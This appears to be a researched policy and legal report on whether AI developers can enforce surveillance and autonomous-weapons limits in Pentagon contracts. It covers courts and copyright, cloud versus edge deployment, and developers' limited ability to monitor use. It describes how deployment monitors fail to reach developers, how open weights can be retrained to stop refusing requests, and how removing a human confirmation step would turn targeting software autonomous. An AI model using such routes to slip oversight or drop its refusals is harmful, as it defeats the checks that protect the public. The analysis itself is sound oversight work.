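An agreement with no provision for disputes may leave the developer without a clear route to court. According to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute, the Court of Federal Claims should be able to hear such disputes under the Tucker Act, the law that lets people sue the government for money owed under a contract. McDowell is less confident in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, calling the situation a "jurisdictional black hole". She proposes requiring a clause that obliges the government to pay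 money, so that the court clearly has authority.

### Could OpenAI terminate its agreement?

OpenAI says that if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it", though it says it does not expect this to happen. Its claim about termination would be roughly right for a contract between two private companies, since a serious breach by one side usually allows the other to end the contract.

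A developer probably could not enforce a written prohibition against a government under a standard procurement contract. If the contract included Alternate I, OpenAI would have to keep performing until the dispute was resolved. Even with the basic clause, OpenAI would take a large risk by stopping work, because a board might later decide that the Pentagon had not broken the terms. OpenAI would then have abandoned its contract and might owe the government money. The risk grows with the vagueness of the usage term. A company that stopped work over what counts as "intentional" surveillance could lose its contract if the board interpreted that word differently.

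Under an other transaction agreement, OpenAI could terminate if the agreement gave it that right. If the agreement did not mention termination, general contract law might also allow it. The published excerpts contain no termination clause and the contract type is unknown, so nobody outside the negotiations can check OpenAI's statement.

Even a clear right to terminate would be a crude remedy, because it would end the permitted uses along with the forbidden one. A hospital planner and a logistics officer would lose the model because of what one intelligence office did. OpenAI would lose the revenue and any influence over later uses. A company would therefore probably terminate only over a very serious breach, and the Pentagon would know that.

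Tillipman also objects that by the time a company terminates the contract, the government has already done what the term prohibited. She adds that the government may refuse to give up the model, citing a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### When an integrator holds the contract

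The developer is in a weaker position when an integrator sells the finished system. The Pentagon then has a contract with the integrator, which has a separate contract with the developer. If officers use the system for a forbidden purpose, the developer's most obvious claim is against the integrator. But the integrator may have done nothing wrong, and it may have to keep working for the Pentagon during a dispute.

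HEALTHeSTATE, a subcontractor to ASM Research, supplied the base software for an Army system that stores veterinary records. It later accused the government of exceeding its license, relying on an end-user license agreement included in the program's code. But the program's settings kept that agreement from appearing on screen. The Federal Circuit ruled that the company had no contract with the government on those terms because no official with authority to sign for the government had seen them.

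An AI usage policy could fail in the same way. The partner platforms agreed to Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work, but that alone would not show that the Pentagon had accepted it. A careful developer would have its limits written into the integrator's contract with the government and shown to an official who can bind the Pentagon, because otherwise it may have a promise only from Palantir.

A developer that sells to the government through another company may still be able to bring a claim. Hogan Lovells' *Tech company that sells indirectly to government may proceed with breach claims* describes a 2024 case in which Avue Technologies had licensed software to a federal agency through a reseller. A board dismissed Avue's claim, but the Federal Circuit revived it because Avue had plausibly alleged that it was a party to the government's contract. The ruling allowed Avue to argue its case but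 did not decide the claim in its favor.

These layers also matter for case B. Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that one successful entry in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest came from a team led by Applied Intuition, an autonomous software company. The team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. If the Pentagon's agreement is with the team leader, OpenAI's own terms with the Pentagon may not cover the swarm, in which case OpenAI would have to rely on its terms with Applied Intuition.

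### Copyright leads to damages, not an order to stop

Besides breach of contract, a software company may be able to claim copyright infringement. It owns the copyright in its program, and a customer who copies the program beyond what the license allows infringes that copyright. If the customer is private, the company could ask a court to order it to stop copying.

A developer cannot enforce a written prohibition against the federal government. Under section 1498(b), in the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, a copyright owner can only sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation", generally for infringement in the three years before it sued. The same rule covers contractors and subcontractors that infringe while working for the government with its consent. Such an integrator can therefore get a copyright suit in an ordinary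 federal court dismissed, as the law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026) explains.

In effect, the government can take a license without the developer's permission and pay for it later, much as it can take land for a road. A developer that does not want to sell a particular use is compensated for it but cannot block it.

### What the Navy paid for 429,567 copies

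The Federal Circuit's decision in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) shows how low that price can be. Bitmanagement makes software for viewing 3D graphics, which the Navy used to display its bases in virtual reality. The Navy got it through a reseller, at first with licenses for 100 specific computers.

In 2012, the two sides agreed on a "floating" license. The Navy could install the software on any number of computers, but only 20 people could use it at once. To enforce the cap, the Navy agreed to use a tracking program called Flexera, which was supposed to stop the software from opening when all the licenses were in use.

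The Navy began a much wider rollout in 2013 and eventually made 429,567 copies. Flexera did not work as intended, so nothing enforced the cap. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 and lost at trial in 2019, when the judge found that the Navy had an implied license to make the copies, according to WilmerHale, Bitmanagement's law firm. In February 2021, the appeals court reversed the decision. It agreed that the Navy had an implied license but held that using Flexera was a condition of that license, so the Navy had infringed the copyright.

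The company still had to prove what it had lost. It asked for $200 for every copy:

429,567 × $200 = $85,913,400

The trial judge instead estimated what license the two sides would have agreed on in 2013 for the way the Navy actually used the software. Few of the copies had ever been opened. The judge concluded that the Navy would have bought licenses for 597 individual users at $200 each, plus 100 floating licenses at $350 each:

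(597 × $200) + (100 × $350) = $154,400

The award was less than 0.2% of what Bitmanagement claimed, or about 36 cents per copy. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued. The company also received some compensation for the delay.

A newer case, the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), more closely resembles the use of AI on a classified network. The Pentagon had licensed software from 4DD for combining military health records. The software could detect unauthorized copies, but turning that feature on would have created security risks for the government's networks, so the government monitored its own compliance. The government's lead contractor then made thousands of unauthorized copies. While 4DD was negotiating payment for them, an official ordered the deletion of every copy in a government test center.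 The trial court later ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions for destroyed evidence.

| | Bitmanagement | 4DD |
|---|---|---|
| Use beyond the license | Most of 429,567 copies, without the agreed tracking | 290,334 processor-core licenses and 171,421 user licenses |
| Sum claimed | $85.9 million on appeal | More than $5 billion |
| Sum awarded | $154,400 | $12.7 million, partly overturned |
| Lawsuit filed | July 2016 | August 2015 |
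| Outcome | Award upheld in January 2025 | Sent back to the trial court in July 2026 |

4DD might eventually get more, because the appeals court ruled that the trial judge should not have reduced the price based on the Pentagon's later, unforeseeable decision to drop the software. But the court also removed $150,000 that the judge had awarded for willful infringement, since the government owes compensation but not punitive damages. More than eleven years after suing, 4DD has asked for a rehearing, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026).

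### Copying compared with purpose

A limit on copying and a limit on purpose share a basic weakness in that the customer holds most of the evidence. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three relevant years and had not tracked use outside its virtual reality system.

However, proving what a model was used for is harder than proving that software was copied. An investigator can count the installations on a network, but the requests in case A would not by themselves show what the profiles were for.

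Damages for a prohibited use are also harder to calculate. Courts estimate what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed to in a negotiation. That method suited Bitmanagement, which wanted to sell more licenses. Anthropic refused to sell permission for mass surveillance at any price, so a court would have to invent a figure for a license the company would never have offered. The figure might be small, because in both software cases the trial judge thought the government would have had the stronger bargaining position, and the Pentagon could point out that other developers accept "any lawful use" for no extra charge.

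Using a model for a forbidden purpose might not infringe copyright. Bitmanagement won on liability because the tracking was a condition of the Navy's permission to make copies. If it had been a separate promise, the company would have had only a contract claim. A developer could likewise try to draft its usage policy as a condition. But in a cloud-only deployment, the analysts in case A send requests to a data center and never copy the model, so it is unclear what they would have copied without permission. Copyright is more likely to help the developer if the Pentagon holds the weights and runs them for a use the license excludes.

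A usage policy would therefore probably be harder to enforce than the terms in the two software cases. Those companies had numerical limits, market prices and a fairly clear breach, but they still spent years in court and recovered only a small part of what they claimed.

### Disputes that turn on military secrets

A court may also refuse to decide the dispute. The government can invoke the state-secrets privilege, which protects military secrets from disclosure in court. In the classic case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), widows of civilians killed in a bomber crash had to continue their suit without the Air Force's accident report. A developer suing over case B might have to prove, without seeing any record of the mission, that drones chose their own targets.

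The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). In 1988, the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft for $4.8 billion. The project fell badly behind schedule, and in 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies argued that their delays were excusable because the government had failed to share what it already knew about building stealth aircraft.

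To decide that, a court had to find out what the government knew. Ten members of the companies' legal team received access to secret programs, but witnesses still revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers had clearance to hear, and the trial court stopped the inquiry. Twenty years after the Navy ended the contract, the Supreme Court held that the government could not recover its $1.35 billion and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them, leaving each side with the money and property it had when the suit began.

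This rule could occasionally help a developer. Suppose OpenAI stopped work because of a secret breach, and the Pentagon demanded its money back. If OpenAI had good evidence for its defense but a full trial would expose secrets, a court might refuse to help the Pentagon too. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that suppliers can plan for this, for example by negotiating when the government pays, and a developer is safer if it is paid in advance.

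None of this would stop the forbidden use, however. The Court also called its approach "the option of last resort" and limited it to cases where secrets block a valid defense. A developer that sued over a breach would more likely face the ordinary privilege and have to prove its claim without the secret evidence.

U.S. courts must dismiss any suit by a spy against the government that depends on proving a secret espionage relationship. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a couple who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War sued because the agency had stopped supporting them. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without examining the evidence, mainly to keep the existence of such relationships secret. That concern hardly applies to OpenAI or Google, whose work for the Pentagon is public knowledge. It might apply to a secret side agreement with an intelligence agency, and a developer that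 signs one should probably assume it can never enforce the agreement in court.

### Why written terms still matter

Written terms can have some effect without a court. Most officials try to follow the rules they know about, and a lawyer in the Pentagon office in case A might stop the project after reading that the contract bans tracking Americans with purchased data. A specific term like that one works better than a ban on "unconstrained monitoring".

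The Pentagon fought with Anthropic for months over contract terms, which suggests that it takes them seriously. Officials seldom fight that long over words they expect to ignore, though they may have cared mainly about the principle or about a model refusing a request.

A developer can also refuse to renew a contract, as Google did with Project Maven, without having to prove a breach. Short agreements make this threat more useful, because a two-year deal gives the developer a regular chance to leave without abandoning a contract. The written terms give it a public reason for leaving that is more persuasive than general unease about military work.

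The terms also give employees, journalists and members of Congress something to cite. OpenAI changed its surveillance terms within days of publishing them, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. The critics had no legal rights under the contract, but they could point to the words they thought were too weak. A senator who learned about case A could ask why the Pentagon had broken its promise on purchased data, which is a harder question to avoid than whether buying such data is wise.

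This kind of pressure requires people to know both the contract's terms and what the military is doing. Toh and Ayoub found that even basic information about the Pentagon's AI systems, including whether their use follows the rules, is often hidden from Congress and the public. If the office in case A keeps its project secret, nobody outside can compare it with the contract.

Tillipman's main objection would remain even if enforcement worked. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement law was never meant to settle questions about surveillance or lethal force. A statute is debated publicly and applies to every supplier, while a contract binds only the parties that signed it. Those parties can change it in private or, as with OpenAI's March additions, announce the changes in a chief executive's social media post. The Pentagon can also avoid one developer's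 strict terms by buying from another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

Despite these objections, the limits are worth including in a contract. A weak promise from the Pentagon is better than none, provided the company does not present it to the public as a guarantee.

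## Which military uses does cloud-only access rule out?

Cloud-only access prevents a model from being used in the last seconds of an attack or in any weapon that has lost its connection, but it rules out little else. A model in a data center can still propose targets, plan for a group of drones and write their software. It can also do everything in case A.

### Five ways to supply a model

A developer's control over a model depends more on who operates the machines than on whether the model runs in the cloud. The table lists five ways to supply a model, starting with the one that leaves the developer the most control.

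| Supply option | Who can change the model | Who can copy the weights | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud service | The developer | The developer | The developer, at any moment |
| Government cloud region run by a cloud company | The developer makes new versions; the cloud company and the government decide when to install them | The cloud company, unless encryption prevents it | The cloud company or the government; the developer only if it has kept access |
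| Disconnected data center | Whoever runs the data center installs new versions | Whoever runs it, unless encryption prevents it | Whoever runs it |
| Edge deployment | Whoever maintains the devices | Anyone who holds a device and gets past its protections, including an enemy | Whoever holds the device; a remote command works only over a live link |
| Openly published weights | Anyone | Anyone | Each user, for that user's copy only |

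Claude Gov is close to the second option, since Anthropic could not reach a model after its partners had deployed it. OpenAI appears to have kept more control. Altman told employees that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). But OpenAI's announcement does not name the operator of the data centers, so the arrangement is hard to place in the table. Google told Reuters that it provides access to its commercial models through an API, according to Fudan University. An API lets a customer send requests to a model without receiving its weights.

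A developer might have the software in a disconnected data center stop working when a license expires, but the developer can't send commands there.

Edge deployment further weakens the developer's control over its model. TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* describes a battlefield system in which a device that loses its link keeps running the last approved model. If the developer withdrew permission while the device was disconnected, the device would keep running the model until it reconnected.

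The largest models are also too big for a small drone. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer that some drones carry, has at most 16. OpenAI's promise to keep its models off drones therefore excludes a use that was already barely feasible for its best models. But a warship has room for several racks of servers, and the published terms do not specify whether those would count as cloud or edge.

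### OpenAI's edge argument

OpenAI says its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that such a weapon has to make decisions in real time, in places where an enemy can cut its connection, so the model has to be inside the weapon.

On February 26, before OpenAI had a deal, Altman proposed a contract that would exclude uses "unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

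Anthropic rejected the same solution, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*. During its negotiations with the Pentagon, someone suggested that the department could promise to keep Claude in the cloud, where it might compile intelligence before an operation but would not make kill decisions. Anthropic replied that drones can now connect to data centers through mesh networks, in which each device relays signals for the others. The military will want to keep that connection whenever it can, because the models in the data center are more capable than any on board. The Atlantic describes the boundary between cloud and edge as gradual.

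A weapon that needs a distant data center for every decision can still kill people. OpenAI is right that such a weapon is fragile, because an enemy with a good jammer could disable it, but many enemies do not have good jammers. The argument also relies on one model doing all the work, when in practice several programs can divide the work.

### Which steps of an attack can wait?

Suppose the drones in case B are searching a valley for a type of armored vehicle, with help from a language model in a US data center. All the figures here are illustrative. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal needs about 0.12 seconds to cross 12,000 kilometers of cable and come back. If the last part of the route goes through a satellite 36,000 kilometers up, the round trip takes about 0.48 seconds more. The model itself is the slowest part. If it needs 3 seconds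 to examine an image and write a short answer, the total is:

0.12 + 0.48 + 3 = 3.6 seconds

In those 3.6 seconds, a vehicle driving at 36 kilometers an hour moves 36 meters, and a drone diving at 40 meters a second moves 144 meters.

| Step | Time available | Could the distant model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a possible target | Minutes, in a slow search | Yes, if the drones can send enough footage |
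| Identifying it | Seconds if it is moving, hours if it is parked | Usually |
| Choosing a weapon, here which drone attacks | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Approving the attack | As long as the target stays within reach | Yes, if the designers let software approve |
| Guiding the drone to impact | About 0.03 seconds per correction, at 30 corrections a second | No |
| Assessing the damage | Minutes to hours | Yes |

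Cloud-only access clearly rules out only guidance, because the signal alone takes too long, however fast the model becomes. But guidance doesn't need a language model, since missiles have steered themselves for decades with much simpler software. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often run a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi to make split-second judgments about what the camera sees, and use cloud computing for everything else.

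A cloud model could take part in a fully autonomous attack. It would compare footage from drones with a commander's description of the target, pick out a vehicle and send its position to one of the drones, which a small onboard program would steer. No one would approve any of these steps, and if the target were a parked radar truck, they could take as long as an hour.

OpenAI could argue that its model would only be advising such a weapon, not "powering" it. That is reasonable if a person reads the advice and decides, but if the drone acts on every answer automatically, the model has effectively chosen the target.

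Cloud-only access is a more serious obstacle for some defensive weapons. Emil Michael told Pirate Wires that missile defense needs automation, and that AI might distinguish a decoy from a real missile and choose which weapon to fire. A missile flying at 1,000 meters a second would travel 3.6 kilometers during a 3.6-second wait for the distant model, and that wait is far too long for a ship's gun. Michael said Anthropic was open to automation in missile defense. Cloud-only access could block this use, which Anthropic might accept, while allowing a slow attack on a parked truck, which Anthropic would refuse.

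### Proposing targets in Maven

The Maven Smart System is the best-known example of a language model supporting attacks from a data center. Palantir built it for the Pentagon, and it grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label and selects a target. The software then ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

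Claude has provided Maven's language features. A former technology chief of the program said language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. An unnamed official at the agency that runs much of the imagery work credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

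In the war with Iran that began on February 28, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report summarized in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, Maven also helped choose the weapons. These accounts do not separate what Claude did from what the vision models and Palantir's own software did. But even if Claude did only part of the work, Maven shows that AI can help with most steps of an attack without being on board a weapon.

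This use falls outside Anthropic's weapons exception because a person still orders each strike, but it is less clear how much that person can check. The US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel and had probably prepared some targets in advance, so this does not mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to decide. However, Maven also lets far fewer people do the work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

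Turning this system into case B would take only a small technical change. A programmer could remove the screen on which an officer confirms the strike and let the top-ranked option go ahead. Claude would still do the same work in the same data center, so the system would comply with a cloud-only rule as fully as before.

### Planning for a group of drones

The Pentagon's drone swarm contest would bring language models closer to the weapons. In January, the Pentagon asked companies for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases, from software development to real-world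 tests. On November 19, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program and would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

OpenAI's technology is meant only to translate the commander's orders. It would not operate the drone swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets, according to sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026).

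Translation can still affect who gets attacked. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes a sample order from the Pentagon's guidance to contestants, which is to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A drone cannot carry out that order until something turns "threat" into a rule it can apply. If the model writes "any tracked vehicle", the drones may attack a farmer's bulldozer, which the rule "any vehicle that has fired" would exclude. A commander who reads the rule before the drones leave can catch the mistake, so this risk depends heavily on whether the software displays its translation and waits for an answer.

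The model is also unlikely to stay in the cloud. The guidance requires the orchestrator to work with an unreliable connection, and says it "may also eventually need to be run in a disconnected, edge environment". OpenAI's cloud-only terms would rule out using its closed models there. But by then the contest would have produced a working design, and another company's model could take over the translating.

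A related Pentagon experiment on January 8 suggests how the onboard part might work. One "brain" drone led three expendable ones, which hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The defense contractor Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets, which puts the test outside case B. However, the Pentagon's narrator said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit", which sounds much closer to case B.

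Google's proposal was among the successful ones in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest before the company withdrew, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google officially cited a lack of resources, not its ethics review. Withdrawing limited Google's own part in the contest more completely than any form of cloud access could, but the other entrants continued. Anthropic reportedly submitted a proposal too, according to Transformer. It may have seen no conflict with its weapons exception as long as a person approves the targets.

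### Writing software that runs on the device

A cloud model can also help build a weapon that operates without it. Suppose engineers have 50,000 drone photographs and need to know which ones show tanks. A large model in a data center labels them in an afternoon and writes the code to train a small vision model on the labeled photographs. The engineers put the small model on a drone, where it recognizes tanks without needing a network connection. The large model's developer has no control over the small model, even though the large one never left the data center.

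CSIS thinks the government may already use AI agents such as Claude Code to write Maven's own software, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. Michael has publicly praised Claude's coding.

The written terms do not clearly cover this kind of help either. Under OpenAI's contract, its system may not "independently direct" certain autonomous weapons, but a model that labels photographs does not direct a weapon. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is broader, but it is unclear whether the ban covers a programmer asking Claude to fix an error in a drone's image-recognition code. A strict rule would be hard to apply, because the same code could help a rescue drone find a stranded hiker.

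### Why the cloud does not prevent case A

Every step of the profiling in case A takes place in a data center, and none is urgent. An analyst can wait a minute for an answer or leave the job running overnight.

The cloud is the best place for this work because the office can run many copies of a model there at once. If each profile takes 10 seconds, profiling two million people would take one copy about 231 days and a thousand copies less than six hours.

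According to The Atlantic, the bulk data that the Pentagon wanted to analyze with Claude could have included not only locations but also Google searches, credit-card transactions and questions people had asked a chatbot, and the Pentagon could have cross-referenced them all.

OpenAI does not really claim that cloud-only deployment prevents mass surveillance. It lists cloud-only deployment among its reasons why the agreement rules out autonomous weapons, but does not mention it in the parallel answer about mass surveillance. Altman's February memo is less clear, because it gives "domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons" as examples of uses that are "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". He presumably meant that surveillance was unlawful and that the weapons were unsuited to the cloud.

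Cloud access can help indirectly because it lets the developer run classifiers and perhaps notice what the analysts are doing. Any protection in case A then comes from those checks.

### What openly published weights change

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Michael said the suppliers included open source, "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). He presented the variety as a lesson from relying on a single partner, clearly meaning Anthropic. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon has released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" in such deals.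 Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the eight companies insist on cloud-only access.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot limit the model to the cloud. Anyone who downloads the weights of NVIDIA's Nemotron models can run them in a data center, on a ship or, if the model is small enough, on a drone. The license that NVIDIA (2026) released in April for its open models is perpetual and irrevocable, and it allows users to modify the models and pass them on. It does not ban use for surveillance or weapons. Users must obey export and sanctions law, and they lose the license if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. NVIDIA therefore could not use the license to stop case A or case B.

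NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a Palantir product that lets government agencies run customized Nemotron models on their own isolated machines, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. NVIDIA's examples are civilian, such as food safety and highways, but an agency that can retrain a model on its own data can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, without outside approval.

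Publishing a model's weights does not restrict what a military uses the model for, but it helps the military trust the model because outside researchers can inspect it for flaws. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open source improves safety and security, according to TechSpot.

OpenAI's cloud-only promise covers only the models it supplies under the agreement. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one needs only about 16 gigabytes of memory, and the Pentagon could put it on a vehicle or a large drone without asking OpenAI.

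The better a developer's model is than the free open-weight alternatives, the more the developer's limits matter. Reflection, one of the eight companies, had not yet released a model when the Pentagon announced its agreement. Switching models is also slow on classified networks, and Michael admitted that he could not easily "turn on a few other models" to replace Claude. Commanders might lose a lot by using a weaker model for a hard task, such as planning a campaign with incomplete intelligence. Case A is much easier, because cleaning up location records and matching them to home addresses does not take the best model available. An office that ran into one developer's limits could probably use an open model instead.

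## How would a developer learn of a prohibited use, and could it cut off access?

A developer that relies on a usage policy may never find out that a military customer broke it, because the customer usually holds the records. Anthropic was in that position with Claude Gov. OpenAI says it can check compliance itself, but it has published little about how. Microsoft faced a similar problem with an Israeli military unit and learned the essentials from journalists. Whether a supplier can cut off access depends on who runs the machines and what the contract allows.

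### What Anthropic can see

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's behavior, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Because Anthropic cannot read the prompts either, the court called its usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

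The ruling does not specify who can read the scores. Presumably the Pentagon or a contractor can, since the model runs on their systems. If the analysts in case A asked Claude to list where 10,000 Americans worship, the request might get a high score, but only people working for the Pentagon or a company it pays would be able to notice.

Most of these facts come from a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in describing itself as powerless, because the government argued that it could sabotage the model. But the government had an equally strong interest in proving Ramasamy wrong, and it offered no evidence against the declaration. The government also relied on the part about how the Pentagon tests new models. It had audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or accidental intrusions and did not claim to have found any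 wrongdoing.

This makes some of Anthropic's assurances hard to rely on. In February, a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with its usage policy "in all cases" (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Without prompts or scores, Anthropic could base that confidence only on what its partners and officials told it and on the absence of complaints. Neither would reveal case A, in which the analysts think their work is legal and don't mention it to anyone.

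A developer sometimes learns of a prohibited use because a customer asks permission for it. In 2025, contractors working with federal law enforcement asked Anthropic to allow some tasks its terms prohibited, including surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic declined (Albergotti, 2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*). A customer may also complain when a model refuses a request. But an analyst who believes a task is allowed and gets a useful answer has no reason to contact the developer.

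### OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify"

OpenAI says the way it deploys its models "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. This is plausible up to a point. If OpenAI's own programs check each request on its way to the model, OpenAI can see far more of how its models are used than Anthropic could with Claude Gov.

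However, the public evidence for the claim is OpenAI's own announcement, published a day after it reached the agreement, which describes what the setup will do. OpenAI does not say there whether its employees can read the requests and the classifiers' results, or whether only the programs can. It also does not say whether those records may leave the classified network, how long anyone keeps them, or what happens after an alert. These details matter because a monitor's results may never reach the developer, as is the case with Claude Gov.

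Even if OpenAI's cleared staff could read every request in case A, they might never learn from them that the office had bought the data or that the purpose of the work was to track people.

Case B is harder. A model in a data center might receive a photograph and a question about whether it shows a certain type of armored vehicle. The request could look the same whether an officer reads the answer and decides what to do or a drone attacks as soon as the answer is yes. The software that determines whether the answer goes to an officer or triggers an attack runs on the Pentagon's or an integrator's machines, so OpenAI's records would not contain it.

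OpenAI may therefore be able to detect some violations, but "verify" is too strong a word for what it has described. To rule out violations, it would need to know how the military uses the model's answers.

OpenAI's employees may also hesitate to ask about military operations. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) quotes a CNBC transcript in which Altman told OpenAI staff that they do not get to weigh in on particular operations. Altman did not give up the right to act on a breach of contract by saying this, but asking about an operation is often the only way to find out whether there was a breach, as Anthropic's experience with Venezuela suggests.

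### The question about the Venezuela raid

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a raid that killed dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban soldiers and guards. Sources disagree about how the military used Claude. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military used it to prepare for the raid, while two told Axios that the military also used it during the raid. Albergotti reports that Claude appeared, through Palantir's software, on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but argues that it played no meaningful role. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a customized Palantir application.

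The Pentagon's account of what followed comes mostly from unnamed officials. Soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. One official told Axios that the Anthropic official's question implied disapproval "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Another told Fox News that the Palantir executive had been alarmed.

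Emil Michael later gave a similar account under his own name. On the All-In podcast in March, he recalled thinking about the next fight: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Michael took the concern to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized they depended on one supplier and had no alternative.

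Anthropic called the Pentagon's version "false" and said its talks with partners had been routine and technical. Amodei repeated the denial when Hegseth raised the episode in person on February 24, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

The two accounts may describe the same conversation. An engineer could have a purely technical reason to ask whether Claude had been running that night, such as checking how it performed under load, and a nervous partner could hear the question as a moral objection. Anthropic suggested in the appeals case that there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Nobody has published a record of what was said, and the Northern District of California found that the government's evidence did not show whether the Anthropic executive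 had been worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

It is also unclear whether anyone suspected a prohibited use. A raid by soldiers is neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous warfare. Michael wrote in a memo to Hegseth that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned, but the D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the terms prohibited that use.

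Whatever the executive meant by the question, Michael's memo listed it among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a national security risk. A developer that can't see how the military uses its model has few ways to find out other than asking, and its integrator has good reason to side with the Pentagon, which is a much larger customer than any AI developer. After January, an employee at another company who wondered about a particular mission might well decide not to ask.

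### The school strike in Minab

The US military reportedly used Maven with Claude to help choose targets in the war with Iran. During that war, a US strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

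In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, 2026). His uncertainty is consistent with what the court found about Anthropic's access. To learn more, Anthropic would need Maven's records of what Claude suggested, what the analysts saw and how long they looked at it. The Pentagon and Palantir control those records.

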